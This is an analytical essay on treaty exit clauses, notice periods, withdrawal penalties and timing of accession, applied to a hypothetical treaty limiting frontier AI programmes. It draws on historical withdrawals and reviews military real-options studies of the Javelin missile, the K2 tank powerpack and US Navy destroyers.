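North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and international inspectors' demand to visit two sites it hadn't declared. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. This time it blamed American threats and a resolution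 by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

North Korea could resume quickly because it had frozen its plutonium programme in 1994 without dismantling it. It still had the reactor and the spent fuel, and it restarted the reactor within weeks of leaving the treaty. But it didn't test a nuclear weapon until October 2006, more than three and a half years after leaving, so a notice period of one day made little difference to how long that took.

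The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which tightly restricted defences against long-range missiles, was more orderly. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them.

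The treaty had allowed research, so the United States already had a team and a design, but it still took until July 2004 to put the first interceptor in its silo in Alaska. Russia reacted the day after the treaty ended by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear arsenals. The retained share leaves out the harm from reactions like this, which a government would have to subtract from what it gained by resuming.

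The most recent withdrawals are from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave six months' notice on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited the military threat from Russia. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, but mines are cheap and the technology is old, so a state can restock soon after it leaves, and λ for mines is close to zero. A frontier AI programme is more like missile defence, and it would lose value faster.

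Ukraine needed the exit more than any of the five but couldn't use it, because a state that is at war when its notice expires remains bound by the convention until the war ends. Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which the text doesn't provide for. An exit clause with this kind of wartime exception may preserve none of the option in the emergency for which a state wanted to keep it.

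### Penalties, sanctions and attack

A state that leaves lawfully has broken no promise, so the other parties can't punish it under the treaty. They can still cut off its trade or its access to chips. In the 150-or-50 example, a state that retained 69 per cent of the value would gain only 3 by resuming, so any sanctions costing it more than 3 would make the right to leave worthless.

Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, use real options theory to work out when a member should leave a federation or currency union. The member's yearly benefit from the union varies at random, and leaving is final. It should leave once its yearly loss reaches

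r(k + c) + σ/√(2r),

where r is the discount rate, k is its own cost of separating, c is the penalty it pays to the others, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in its benefit. With r at 4 per cent and σ at 1, a member that could leave free of charge should put up with losses of up to 3.5 a year, because things may improve. A penalty of 25 raises that to 4.5.

In this model, a member can wait and leave the treaty later on the same terms. A state that has renounced a programme has less reason to wait, because its idle programme may lose value every year.

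If the exit penalty equals the loss a member's departure causes the others, the member leaves only when the union as a whole is better off ending. If the others gain 4 a year from its membership and the discount rate is 4 per cent, the penalty should be 100 plus their own costs of separating. Huysmans and Crombez mention an exit penalty in the Latin Monetary Union, a nineteenth-century currency union. From 1885, a departing member had to buy back its silver from the other members' banks, when silver had lost much of its value against gold.

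An exit penalty has an upper limit, because nobody will leave lawfully if the consequences of leaving unlawfully are milder. Huysmans and Crombez (2019), in *Making exit costly but efficient*, find that an exit clause with a suitably high penalty doesn't make leaving more likely, since members could already leave by force. A state bound by a technology treaty can also stay in and cheat. If inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden data centre, heavy sanctions for leaving openly will encourage secret programmes.

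A penalty that is too low is also dangerous, because the remaining members may use force against a member that leaves lawfully. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to secede, but in a 2003 debate on the European Union's withdrawal clause, the Irish minister Dick Roche said the Soviets "would send gentlemen in tanks to talk to you" if a republic had used that right.

A state leaving an AI treaty would face a similar risk, and its rivals would learn from its notice when to act. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Suppose the hazard rate of an attack that ends the programme is 0.2 a year, equivalent to about an 18 per cent chance in any one year. Adding this to λ raises it from 0.5 to 0.7. With three months' notice, the share of the option retained then falls from 69 to 59 per cent for a state that can rebuild in six months, and from 32 to 21 per cent for one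 that needs two years.

### What an easy exit does to both prices

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. More states will join a treaty they can leave, and they will accept stricter obligations. But a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in the treaty or to pay them for joining.

The two effects don't cancel out. Suppose the 150-or-50 programme would do harm worth 60 to other states if built. The state will build only in the good case, so the others expect harm of 30 and would pay up to 30 for a permanent promise. The state would accept 25, so a deal is possible.

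With an exit clause that let the state retain 90 per cent of the programme's value, the state would leave in the good case and gain 135 − 100 = 35. Its option would still be worth 17.5, so it would sign for 7.5. But if the delay also reduced the harm to 90 per cent of its original level, the others would expect harm of 27 instead of 30 and would pay only 3 for the treaty. The clause would lower the state's price by 17.5 and the others' offer by 27, so there would no longer be a deal. A penalty of more than 35 for leaving would restore the deal by making exit unprofitable.

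*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion about clauses that let governments suspend trade commitments temporarily. Governments can't foresee how much pressure for protection they will face at home, so such clauses make trade agreements easier to conclude. The penalty for using the clause must be heavy enough that governments don't use it all the time, but light enough that they don't abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe. A temporary suspension is easier to reverse than a restarted AI programme, which suggests that an AI treaty should set a heavier penalty for withdrawal.

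Penalties can also weaken in practice. According to Helfer, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used its main safeguards clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The clause allowed injured trading partners to claim compensation or retaliate, but they used these rights less and less, until the penalty hardly mattered. States that pay for a renunciation shouldn't assume that a penalty written into the treaty will still deter anyone decades later.

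Koremenos and her colleagues argue that states want more flexible agreements when the future is more uncertain. One way to provide flexibility is to give the treaty an end date, as a pause does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years from 1970. Its members had seen how it worked by then, and they extended it indefinitely. Koremenos and Nau also found that exit terms vary with the problem a treaty addresses, and an AI treaty would have two of the problems they studied. Notice periods tend to be longer where members are tempted to cheat, and treaties are more likely to make members wait some years before they may leave where governments need to bind their successors.

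*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) describes how the Paris climate agreement delayed the American withdrawal. President Donald Trump announced it in June 2017, but members couldn't leave for the first three years and then had to give a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and the United States was out for only 107 days. States paying for a renunciation would value such a delay because it protects them from a single government's change of mind. For the renouncing state, the delay adds directly to n.

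Some investment treaties continue to bind a state after it withdraws. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, existing investments stay protected for another 20 years. Huikuri and Shim examined 2,536 investment treaties and found that capital-exporting democracies agreed to longer commitments when the other party was less democratic. They argue that these democracies want easy exits for themselves but trust autocracies less to keep their word. The United States might likewise want a longer commitment from China in an AI treaty, but it would have to accept the same terms itself or offer something in return for better ones.

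An exit clause is most useful when it covers events in which the other parties wouldn't mind the state leaving. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a country outside the treaty builds the programme, and that a member with no programme of its own would then lose 100. Without an exit clause, the member would ask for an extra 20 before signing. If leaving would let it avoid 69 per cent of that loss, it would ask for only about 6. The others would give up little by letting it leave, because the programme they were paying to prevent would already exist elsewhere.

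The "extraordinary events" test lets each state decide whether such an event has happened, so it only resembles a clause of this kind. An AI treaty could instead name an event that inspectors can check, such as a training run above the limit in a non-member country. If that country keeps its run secret, a member may gain the right to leave only after the programme has lost most of its value.

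## Whether a state gains by delaying accession to a restraint treaty

A state can also keep its option by staying out of the treaty until it knows more about its programme. It then faces the same kind of timing problem as a firm deciding when to build a factory. Joining brings a regular benefit, but the state must give up the programme.

Suppose there are two periods, and that membership brings the state 3 in each of them through security, trade or payments from other members. After all its costs, the state's programme will prove to be worth 20 with a chance of 0.3, and otherwise nothing. The state learns which at the end of the first period. If it joins permanently now, it gets 3 + 3 = 6. If it waits, it gets nothing in the first period, and then keeps the programme if it is worth 20 and joins if it isn't:

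0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 3 = 8.1.

Delay is therefore worth 2.1. The state loses 3 by missing a period of membership, but it has a 30 per cent chance of ending up with 20 instead of 3, which is worth 5.1 on average.

As in the earlier examples, the gain from waiting depends on learning. Without learning, waiting would yield the programme's average value of 6, the same as joining at once. The gain also disappears if maintaining the programme for a period costs more than 2.1, or if the chance that it proves valuable is below 3/17 (about 18 per cent).

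### When an exit right makes it better to join now

Now suppose the state can leave after the first period and recover a share s of the 20. Leaving is worthwhile after good news if 20s is more than 3, so s must be above 15 per cent. Joining now then yields

3 + 0.3 × 20s + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 + 6s.

If the state can recover 60 per cent of its programme's value, joining now is worth 8.7, compared with 8.1 for waiting. The two plans are equally good when 5.1 + 6s = 8.1, where s is the share recovered, which gives s = ½. A state should therefore join at once if it could recover more than half of the value, and wait if it could recover less.

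More generally, let m be the benefit of membership per period, P the value of a successful programme and p the chance of success. If the programme proves worthless, the state ends up in the treaty under either plan. So it only has to compare m, the benefit of joining a period early, with p(1 − s)P, the value it expects to lose by having to restart. The retained share it needs is

s = 1 − m/(pP).

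With P still at 20, this gives:

| Benefit of membership per period | Chance of success 0.2 | Chance of success 0.3 | Chance of success 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | Join now in any case | Join now in any case | 50% |

If a state has already built its programme and can keep the equipment, and the idle programme loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, half of the value is gone after about 17 months. Notice and rebuilding together must take less than that for the state to keep more than half.

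A state that still has to pay for its programme needs a much better exit right, because the 20 is net of costs. As in the 150-or-50 example, losing about a third of the programme's value can eliminate nearly all of the net gain.

Before joining a treaty, states seem to care about whether they can leave it. According to research by Huysmans cited in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), the countries that joined the European Union in 2004 campaigned for a withdrawal clause before joining, with support from Britain and Denmark.

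### What a late joiner may lose or gain

The example assumes the treaty will be the same in the second period, whoever joins in the first. In practice, founding members write the rules, choose the inspectors and decide which activities to exempt. If being a founder is worth an extra 1, the retained share needed to justify joining immediately falls from a half to a third.

A state that joins late may also get better terms if the treaty can't work without it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused, the protocol couldn't come into force without Russia. McLean and Stone find that European countries ratified together and offered inducements, such as EU membership, to most of the other participants. A leading AI power could expect similar treatment, but a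 small state with no programme probably couldn't.

Some governments prepare for a treaty by doing more of what it will restrict. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, model the United States and the rest of the world as two players who expect higher past output to give them a higher starting point for cuts. They find evidence of this behaviour and a resulting net increase in world output. An AI treaty that set each member's limit by the computing power it already had would reward states for building data centres during the negotiations.

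Delay may also alarm a rival into starting a programme. If that would leave the state worse off by 10, a 21 per cent chance of it would be enough to cancel the gain of 2.1 from waiting.

Another reason to join early is to bind later governments. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more when they are in office themselves. In the model, more countries sign than would if politicians' preferences were consistent over time, especially when politics is unstable and polarised. A high retained share is therefore a drawback for a government that doesn't trust its successor with an AI programme.

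### When waiting leaves no treaty to join

If the treaty will fail unless the state joins now, waiting yields only the programme's average value of 6. Joining now is then better if the state could recover more than 15 per cent of the programme's value. The threshold is 50 per cent when the treaty would survive without the state.

Two such states can both end up waiting even though both would do better by joining now. Suppose each gets the 3 only while both are members, both can recover 60 per cent, and both will get the same news about their programmes. If both join now, each gets 8.7. If both wait, each gets 8.1. A state that joins alone gets no benefit in the first period and has to restart its programme after good news, so it gets only 5.7. Each state should therefore do what it expects the other to do. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental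 agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) studies countries choosing when to adopt a treaty and also finds that the outcome can be indeterminate.

A minimum-membership rule can solve this problem. If nobody has to stop work until both states have ratified, the state that ratifies first gets 8.1 when the other waits and 8.7 when it doesn't, so it risks nothing by going first. There is some evidence that such rules help. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on who joins environmental treaties, describes Leinaweaver's study of 55 agreements. Those with a participation threshold and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications.

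A ratification threshold that is too demanding lets any required state block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions can't come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the holdouts among them have blocked it for decades.

### When every state waits for the same evidence

Information can't hurt a state that decides alone, because the state can ignore it, but it can hurt a group of states negotiating a treaty. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) shows this with a simple model in which identical countries decide whether to join a climate treaty and then whether to pollute. A polluting country gains 1 and does damage of γ to every country, itself included. Members do what is best for them as a group, so they stop polluting only if there are enough of them that one polluter's damage to the group exceeds 1. The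 treaty ends up with just enough members for this, because if it had more, one could leave and pollute while the others kept restraining themselves.

In an example with ten countries, each country that pollutes gains 1 and does damage of γ to every country, including itself, where γ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55. If the countries never learn which, they act on the average of 0.35. A treaty then needs only three members, because 3 × 0.35 is just over 1. The other seven countries pollute, and each does total damage of 3.5, so the world's net loss is 17.5 on average.

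If the countries learn γ before deciding whether to join, the treaty has seven members when the damage is low and two when it is high. The table compares these cases with one in which the countries learn γ after joining but before deciding whether to pollute.

| When countries learn the damage | Average number of members | Average world loss |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 25 |
| After all decisions | 3 | 17.5 |
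| Before joining | 4.5 | 18.75 |
| After joining, before polluting | 2 | 20.5 |

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, learning before joining generally raises average membership but also raises the average loss, because the treaty is smallest when the damage is greatest. Learning after joining can sometimes support a larger and better treaty.

If Kolstad and Ulph's model carried over to AI, news that the technology was more dangerous than expected would shrink the coalition restraining it. This result depends on the strong assumptions that countries can't punish outsiders or pay them to join, that they pollute either fully or not at all, and that they judge outcomes by averages. Kolstad and Ulph offer the model as a way to understand incentives, not as a forecast. Very cautious governments may do better to wait for the evidence. While the damage is uncertain, fear of the worst case makes even a small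 group restrain itself, so fewer countries need to join.

Learning can also reveal who will win and who will lose. Kolstad and Ulph describe a 1998 model by Na and Shin in which three countries know the total benefit of cooperating but not how it will be divided. All three join if they must decide before finding out, but they never all join if they already know. This is an argument for agreeing on limits to AI before it is clear which country would come out ahead.

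Waiting does less damage if states can revise their decision later. Ulph's *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning* compares countries that commit for all periods with countries that decide again in each one. When countries can decide again, the prospect of learning later has almost no effect on how many join now. The two-period example gives the same result if the retained share is close to 100 per cent, because a state that can leave without loss has no reason to wait.

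### Evidence from ratification dates

Economists have studied when countries ratify environmental treaties more than when they ratify arms treaties. Most of these economists use survival analysis, which estimates how a country's characteristics affect its chance of ratifying in a given period if it hasn't already.

*Ratification of the 1992 Climate Change Convention* (Fredriksson and Gaston, 2000) applied this method to the UN climate convention. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) modelled ratification of the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a game between governments. The table also includes studies by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, by von Stein, and by Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz, all three of which Bellelli and colleagues summarise.

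| Study | Treaty and sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beron and colleagues | Montreal Protocol, 89 countries | Regression on whether each had ratified by 1990, allowing for the choices of trading partners | Little sign of free-riding |
| Wagner | Montreal Protocol, 140 countries, daily dates | Survival model in which countries respond to one another | Countries' influence on one another shortened the delay by 12%, or 208 days |
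| Fredriksson and Gaston | Climate convention, 184 countries up to 1997, daily dates | Survival model | Large emitters and countries with civil liberties ratified sooner |
| von Stein | Climate convention and Kyoto Protocol, up to 140 countries up to 2003, monthly dates | Separate survival model for each treaty | Flexible terms encouraged ratification and strict obligations discouraged it |
| Yamagata and colleagues | Climate convention and Kyoto Protocol, up to 166 countries up to 2008, yearly dates | Survival model allowing for the choices of related countries | Ratification by large countries and strong international ties encouraged others |

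None of these studies can show how often states delayed in order to learn, because a government waiting for information might ratify on the same day as one that is free-riding or has a slow parliament.

Free-riding should make a country less willing to join once others have joined. Wagner found the opposite for the Montreal Protocol, but that treaty bans trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that stay out, which gives them an unusually strong reason to follow. Bellelli and colleagues found that trade ties alone shortened the time to ratification by 11 per cent. A government would also follow others if it was waiting to see whether they could afford to comply, or if it feared for its reputation.

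In Wagner's model, governments delay even though they learn nothing by waiting. The net benefit of membership grows over time, and a government joins when it is large enough. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) adds uncertainty about what each country will gain when others ratify, and lets countries leave as well as join. It uses ratification dates of global treaties from 1980 to 2020. The model allows for more motives, but the dates alone still don't show which one a particular government had.

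Domestic procedure matters too. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 treaties and 162 countries and, according to Bellelli and colleagues, found that countries needing a parliamentary supermajority were slower and less likely to ratify. Cazals and Sauquet studied 41 treaties and found that developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections and rich countries soon after them. Fredriksson and Gaston didn't control for ratification procedures, so some of the differences they attribute to emissions and civil liberties may come from those procedures.

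To tell whether states delayed joining a treaty to wait for information, rather than for other reasons, researchers would need a case where the information arrived at a known time and mattered more to some countries than to others. They could then check whether the countries it mattered to most had held back until it arrived. Cabinet papers might also show why a government delayed, for example why Switzerland took more than seven years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty after signing it.

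The studies suggest that one country's delay can hold up others. In earlier work covering 258 agreements, Bellelli and colleagues estimated that a country is up to 80 per cent more likely to ratify if all its neighbours have done so. They also found that the first year is crucial, because agreements attract fewer ratifications as time passes. Some of that decline must come from the keenest countries joining first, so it doesn't prove that a slow start deters the others.

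### Signature, provisional application and sunset clauses

A state can take a position between full membership and staying out by signing a treaty and delaying ratification. Under the law of treaties, it must then not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't become a party, but it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's detailed obligations.

Suppose signing brings a benefit of 1 in the first period, perhaps because it reassures rivals, and leaves the programme intact. Signing now and deciding on ratification later is worth 9.1, more than waiting (8.1) or joining with a 60 per cent retained share (8.7). If the signatory has to slow its work and the programme loses a tenth of its value, signing is worth only 8.5. Other states may also offer little for a signature if they can see the programme continuing.

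A state can instead apply a treaty provisionally, carrying out the treaty's obligations before it is formally bound. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it can stop by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join. This could change the decision in the example. With twelve months' notice, six months to rebuild and a yearly loss rate of 0.5, a member would retain 47 per cent of the value of its programme. Joining would be worth 7.9, so the state should wait. Without the notice period, it would retain 78 per cent, and applying the treaty at once would be worth 9.8.

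Provisional application can have lasting consequences. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion under the treaty. A state that wants to keep its option would need to settle in advance which obligations continue after provisional application ends.

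A sunset clause ends the treaty on a fixed date unless the members renew it, as Finke's five-year cap would. If the treaty in the example lapses after the first period, a member needs no notice to leave and again retains 78 per cent. Joining at once is worth 1.7 more than waiting, whether or not the others renew it, because a late joiner would lose the second-period benefit too.

The drawback is that members have to bargain again at the end. Boockmann and Thurner (2002), in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, argue that the prospect of renegotiation discourages states from making irreversible investments to comply, because such investments can weaken their position in the next round. A state that had dismantled its data centres would have less to bargain with than one that had only switched them off. Boockmann and Thurner examined 400 environmental treaties and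 supplementary texts, and found that treaties had become less flexible since the 1970s. They suggest that newer treaties demand more irreversible steps, which members want to protect, but they didn't test this statistically.

Short-term treaties may still be the better way to begin. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a trade-off between deep, long-lived agreements with few members and shallow, short-lived ones with many. Countries do better under the shallow agreements, and a small coalition can grow over time. The model concerns a public good that builds up gradually, such as climate protection. A shallow AI treaty would be less useful if one country outside it, or one large training run that it allowed, could do most of the harm.

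## What defence ministries found when they used real options analysis

Governments often expand, shrink or stop weapons programmes without putting a price on the right to do so. In April 1990 the US Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, cut the planned purchase of C-17 transport aircraft from 210 to 120. The Pentagon later raised the number to 180, and Congress then added ten more. *Flexible and Adaptable Ship Options* (Mun and Housel, 2016) describes these changes as options to contract and expand, but gives no value for either.

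Valuing such options is harder for a ministry than for a firm, because a weapons programme has costs but no revenue. Researchers, mostly at the US Naval Postgraduate School, have tried it for an American missile, a South Korean tank and American destroyers. The missile and tank studies reconstruct decisions the ministries had already made, and the destroyer study uses illustrative figures.

### Three ways to guide an anti-tank missile

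In 1986 the US Army wanted to replace the Dragon, an unreliable anti-tank missile, but didn't know which guidance technology would work best. In the programme that became the Javelin, the Army paid three teams of contractors $30 million each to build and fly prototypes. Laser guidance requires the gunner to keep a beam on the target until the missile hits. Fibre-optic guidance lets the gunner steer from cover, using a camera in the missile's nose. Infrared guidance lets the missile follow the target by itself, so the gunner can hide as soon as it is launched.

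*Real Options in Military System Acquisition* (Angelis, Ford and Dillard, 2013) treats the $90 million as the price of an option to buy the most successful design. Dillard had been an assistant project manager on the Javelin. The three authors couldn't measure the benefits in dollars, so they scored each design out of 10 for lethality, tactical advantage, gunner safety and ease of procurement. The scores and chances of success are illustrative. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

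| | Laser | Fibre-optic | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness score | 5.69 | 5.88 | 6.79 |
| Chance that development succeeds | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Programme cost | 180 | 220 | 300 |
| Extra cost of repairing a failure | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Expected cost if the Army always finishes | 200 | 255 | 354 |
| Expected cost if the Army stops after a failure | 108 | 110 | 120 |
| Value of the option to stop | 92 | 145 | 234 |

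If the Army commits to the laser, it pays $180 million and has a 40 per cent chance of paying another $50 million, for an average of $200 million. If it stops after a failure, it pays the $180 million only 60 per cent of the time, for an average of $108 million. Angelis and colleagues conclude that an Army that preferred the laser should have paid at most the difference, $92 million, for all three trials, which is slightly more than it did pay. They would have given more of the money to the riskier designs.

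This comparison is misleading because it assigns no loss to having no missile. The Army always gets a missile if it always finishes, but only 60 per cent of the time if it stops after a failure. The 92 is the 40 per cent chance of failure multiplied by the 230 that the Army would save by stopping, so the option's calculated value is highest when the technology is certain to fail.

A better calculation needs an estimate of W, the value of a working missile to the Army. After a failure, the Army should stop only if W is less than 230. It should commit to the laser at the outset only if W is more than 200. The right to stop is worth most when W is exactly 200, because committing is then worth nothing and the option is worth

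0.6 × (200 − 180) = 12.

By the study's figures, the right to stop the laser programme is worth at most $12 million, and nothing if the Army needs the missile badly enough to repair it.

The contest also let the Army choose among designs. But if it needed a missile and cared only about cost, choosing the cheapest design after the trials would cost 198 on average, only 2 less than committing to the laser. This assumes the designs succeed or fail independently. The main justification for spending $90 million on trials is therefore what the Army learned about performance.

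All three prototypes hit their targets more than 60 per cent of the time. The Army's own cost-effectiveness analysis favoured the laser, but the board that evaluated the bids chose infrared because the gunner could take cover immediately after firing. Gunner survival was not a stated requirement. The effectiveness scores depend just as much on this preference. Moving half the weight on gunner safety to tactical advantage would put the laser ahead of infrared, 6.6 to 5.8.

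About 18 months into full development, the contractors ran into serious trouble with the infrared detectors, the weight and the tracking software. The schedule grew from 36 months to 54, and the cost from $298 million to $443 million. The trials had evidently left much of the technical risk unresolved. The Army continued, and soldiers later fired more than 1,000 Javelins in Iraq and Afghanistan with close to 98 per cent reliability. If the Army had stopped at the first serious failure, it would have lost a weapon it came to value highly.

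### South Korea's tank engine and transmission

A powerpack is the removable unit that holds a tank's engine and transmission. For its new K2 tank, South Korea could buy German powerpacks, build them at home with foreign technology, or develop its own. In 2004 the defence ministry chose to develop its own, partly so that no foreign government could block exports of the tank. No Korean company had made a 1,500-horsepower powerpack. The ministry allowed six years for development, although other countries had taken more than ten to develop such an engine.

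Kim, Giachetti and Park (2018), in *Real Options Analysis for Acquisition of New Technology*, measure the benefit as the saving compared with buying from Germany. Under the original plan, 748 Korean powerpacks would each cost $0.3 million less than German ones, saving $224.4 million. Exporting another 200 would bring in $75.4 million in present value, and development would cost $100 million:

224.4 + 75.4 − 100 = $199.8 million.

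Using foreign technology was much safer and would have saved $124.4 million. Developing a Korean powerpack was valued at $75.4 million more, but that whole difference came from exports, which Kim and colleagues count at their full sale price without subtracting the cost of making them.

The engine passed its tests in 2015, five years late. The transmission never ran the required 320 hours without a defect, and in February 2018 the ministry decided to import transmissions from Germany. Development had cost $189 million, and the ministry now needed only 221 Korean engines. Kim and colleagues calculate that Korea lost $59.5 million compared with buying. Their credit for exports doesn't match the engine price they give, and correcting it raises the loss to about $66 million. Without any exports, the loss would be about $101 million.

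The companies bore much of the loss because they had to pay the extra $89 million caused by the delays. This may help explain why the ministry let the project run on, even though it had the power to stop it.

Kim and colleagues then ask what the ministry could have done at the end of the six years. They simulate 10,000 cases with different numbers of tanks and exports, and add two options for leaving the original plan. The table shows the average saving compared with buying German powerpacks from the start.

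| Course of action after six years | Average saving, $ million | Chance of doing worse than buying |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one year late | 36.1 | 20% |
| Finish two years late | 14.1 | 40% |
| Finish three years late | −4.4 | 58% |
| Finish seven years late | −63.8 | 98% |
| Accept a less reliable powerpack, two years late | 11.2 | 43% |
| Bring in foreign technology, two years late | −32.6 | 79% |

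They advise carrying on only if success within two years is very likely, and accepting a less reliable powerpack if the delay would be more than three years. But the model doesn't estimate how likely the engineers were to finish within any given time, which is what the ministry most needed to know. It also assumes both alternatives were certain to work. The original planners had at least estimated an 80 per cent chance of technical success.

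The average loss for a seven-year delay is close to the loss Kim and colleagues calculate for the actual programme. They chose the simulation's ranges after they knew what had happened, so the match isn't a successful forecast. Their verdict also predates Poland's 2022 order for 180 K2 tanks.

They say South Korea has very rarely stopped developing a weapon, and blame "a culture that does not tolerate failure". Adner and Levinthal made the same objection about companies.

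### Destroyers with room for later weapons

A destroyer should last about 35 years, so its designers can't know which weapons it will eventually need. Mun and Housel examine ways to leave room for changes in the newest version of the US Navy's Arleigh Burke class. In one example, the Navy can install two missile launchers during construction for $228 million, or install one for $118 million and leave space for the second.

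Waiting postpones $110 million of spending. Allowing for the Navy's freedom to decide later reduces the expected cost of the second launcher to $98.5 million in one of Mun and Housel's calculations and $69.9 million in another. They suggest installing it sooner if the chance of war is above 30 per cent. But they don't put a value on the missiles a ship would lack if war came before the launcher was installed, so the example can't show whether 30 per cent is the right threshold.

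In another example, the Navy leaves room for a larger engine that could power future lasers or electromagnetic guns, and saves $32–35 million by not installing extra engines now. In the technical inputs, Mun and Housel wrongly put the output of two standard engines at 95 kilowatts, when their own figure of 105,000 horsepower for four implies about 39,000 kilowatts for two.

They present these examples as demonstrations of a method and explain that the few real applications to flexible ships are secret. *Flexible Ship Options* (Mun, 2018) covered the subject again two years later, also without empirical data.

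The Navy tried a flexible design with its Littoral Combat Ship, which crews were supposed to adapt to different missions by changing its equipment modules. Mun and Housel describe this as a real option. That option is worth little if the ship can't do its job with any of the modules. They also quote a trade publication, Defense Industry Daily, which reported that the Navy had changed its plan for buying the ships four times since 2005 and couldn't reconcile what it wanted with what its main missions required.

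### What stands in for a market price

Mun and Housel report that two naval design researchers, Knight and Singer, object to option pricing because a warship has neither an income nor a market price. Knight adds that the standard method ignores how an option's value depends on other people's decisions. Knight and Singer instead combine option theory with game theory and with evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

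The defence studies use several substitutes for market value:

| Substitute | Where it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness score | Javelin | How much money an extra point is worth |
| Saving compared with another supplier or design | K2, flexible ships | Whether the state needs the weapon at all |
| Comparable commercial prices or salaries | Naval mission support centres | Military benefits that no company sells |
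| Knowledge value added | Naval mission support centres, ship maintenance | Whether the work is useful |

Housel and Valery Kanevsky developed the knowledge value added method. The analyst estimates how long an average person would need to learn to produce each of an organisation's outputs. An output that takes twice as long to learn counts for twice as much. If the organisation has revenue, the analyst divides it among the outputs in proportion to these learning times. If it has none, the analyst can use commercial prices to calculate an artificial revenue.

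Mun and Housel analysed a centre in San Diego that helped naval special forces plan missions. They set its revenue equal to what its staff would earn in the private sector. If those salaries were 30 per cent above military pay, every $100 spent on staff would count as $130 of revenue, so the centre would show a profit on its payroll even if its plans were useless.

They used these revenues to compare three ways of setting up five more centres. The figures are in millions of dollars.

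| Staff and software | NPV | Option value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservists, custom software | 24.4 | 9.4 | 33.8 |
| Regular military staff, off-the-shelf software | 26.6 | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Contractor supplies both | 24.8 | 14.2 | 38.9 |

The contractor is the best choice only because of the options to stop or change course. That result depends on volatilities of 86 to 92 per cent, which Mun and Housel derived from the knowledge-value method. If volatility is 40 per cent or less, regular military staff are the best choice. The high estimates are also hard to reconcile with Mun and Housel's simulation, in which 90 per cent of the contractor's NPVs lay between 24.0 and 25.5.

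The method adds even less to the destroyer study. Mun and Housel score ten possible upgrades for knowledge value, but each score is about 3.14 times the one naval experts had already given that upgrade. The procedure then counts how many criteria favour each upgrade and treats the two scores as separate criteria, so it counts the same expert opinion twice. The financial part of the model also applies a 35 per cent tax rate, although the Navy doesn't pay tax on its savings.

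If negotiators estimated a frontier AI programme's revenue from its salaries, a state could raise its price for renouncing the programme by hiring more engineers. Savings compared with buying foreign models would be easier to check, but they would leave out the security a state hopes to gain from having its own models. An effectiveness score could include security, but negotiators would still have to decide how much to pay for each point.

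The studies also differ in how they handle uncertainty. Kim and colleagues consider the best available technique for research and development to be decision trees combined with discounted cash flows. The Javelin study also uses a tree, because its benefits aren't measured in dollars. Mun and Housel use option formulas and binomial models, which require the volatility estimate that changed their ranking of the mission centres.

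### Whether the studies changed any decisions

None of the three main studies changed the decision it examined. Angelis and colleagues published their study 24 years after the Army chose the infrared missile. Kim and colleagues published theirs eight months after South Korea gave up on its transmission. They found that the ministry had never properly quantified the project's benefits. Mun and Housel recommended testing their method on a real naval project and tracking the results.

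There is almost as little evidence on accuracy. Angelis and colleagues note that repairing the infrared technology cost far more than the original $30 million contract, and consider this consistent with their model. But the model assumed repairs would cost $90 million, whereas full development overran by $145 million. The K2 study compares the original plan with the outcome, which tests the planners' forecasts but not the option values.

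A ship-maintenance example in Mun and Housel's report has similar limits. The report projects that laser scanning would cut the cost of planning ship alterations from $45 million a year to less than $8 million. The Navy had introduced its new maintenance process without this technology, so the saving was hypothetical. Related simulations relied on time savings that the product's vendor had suggested.

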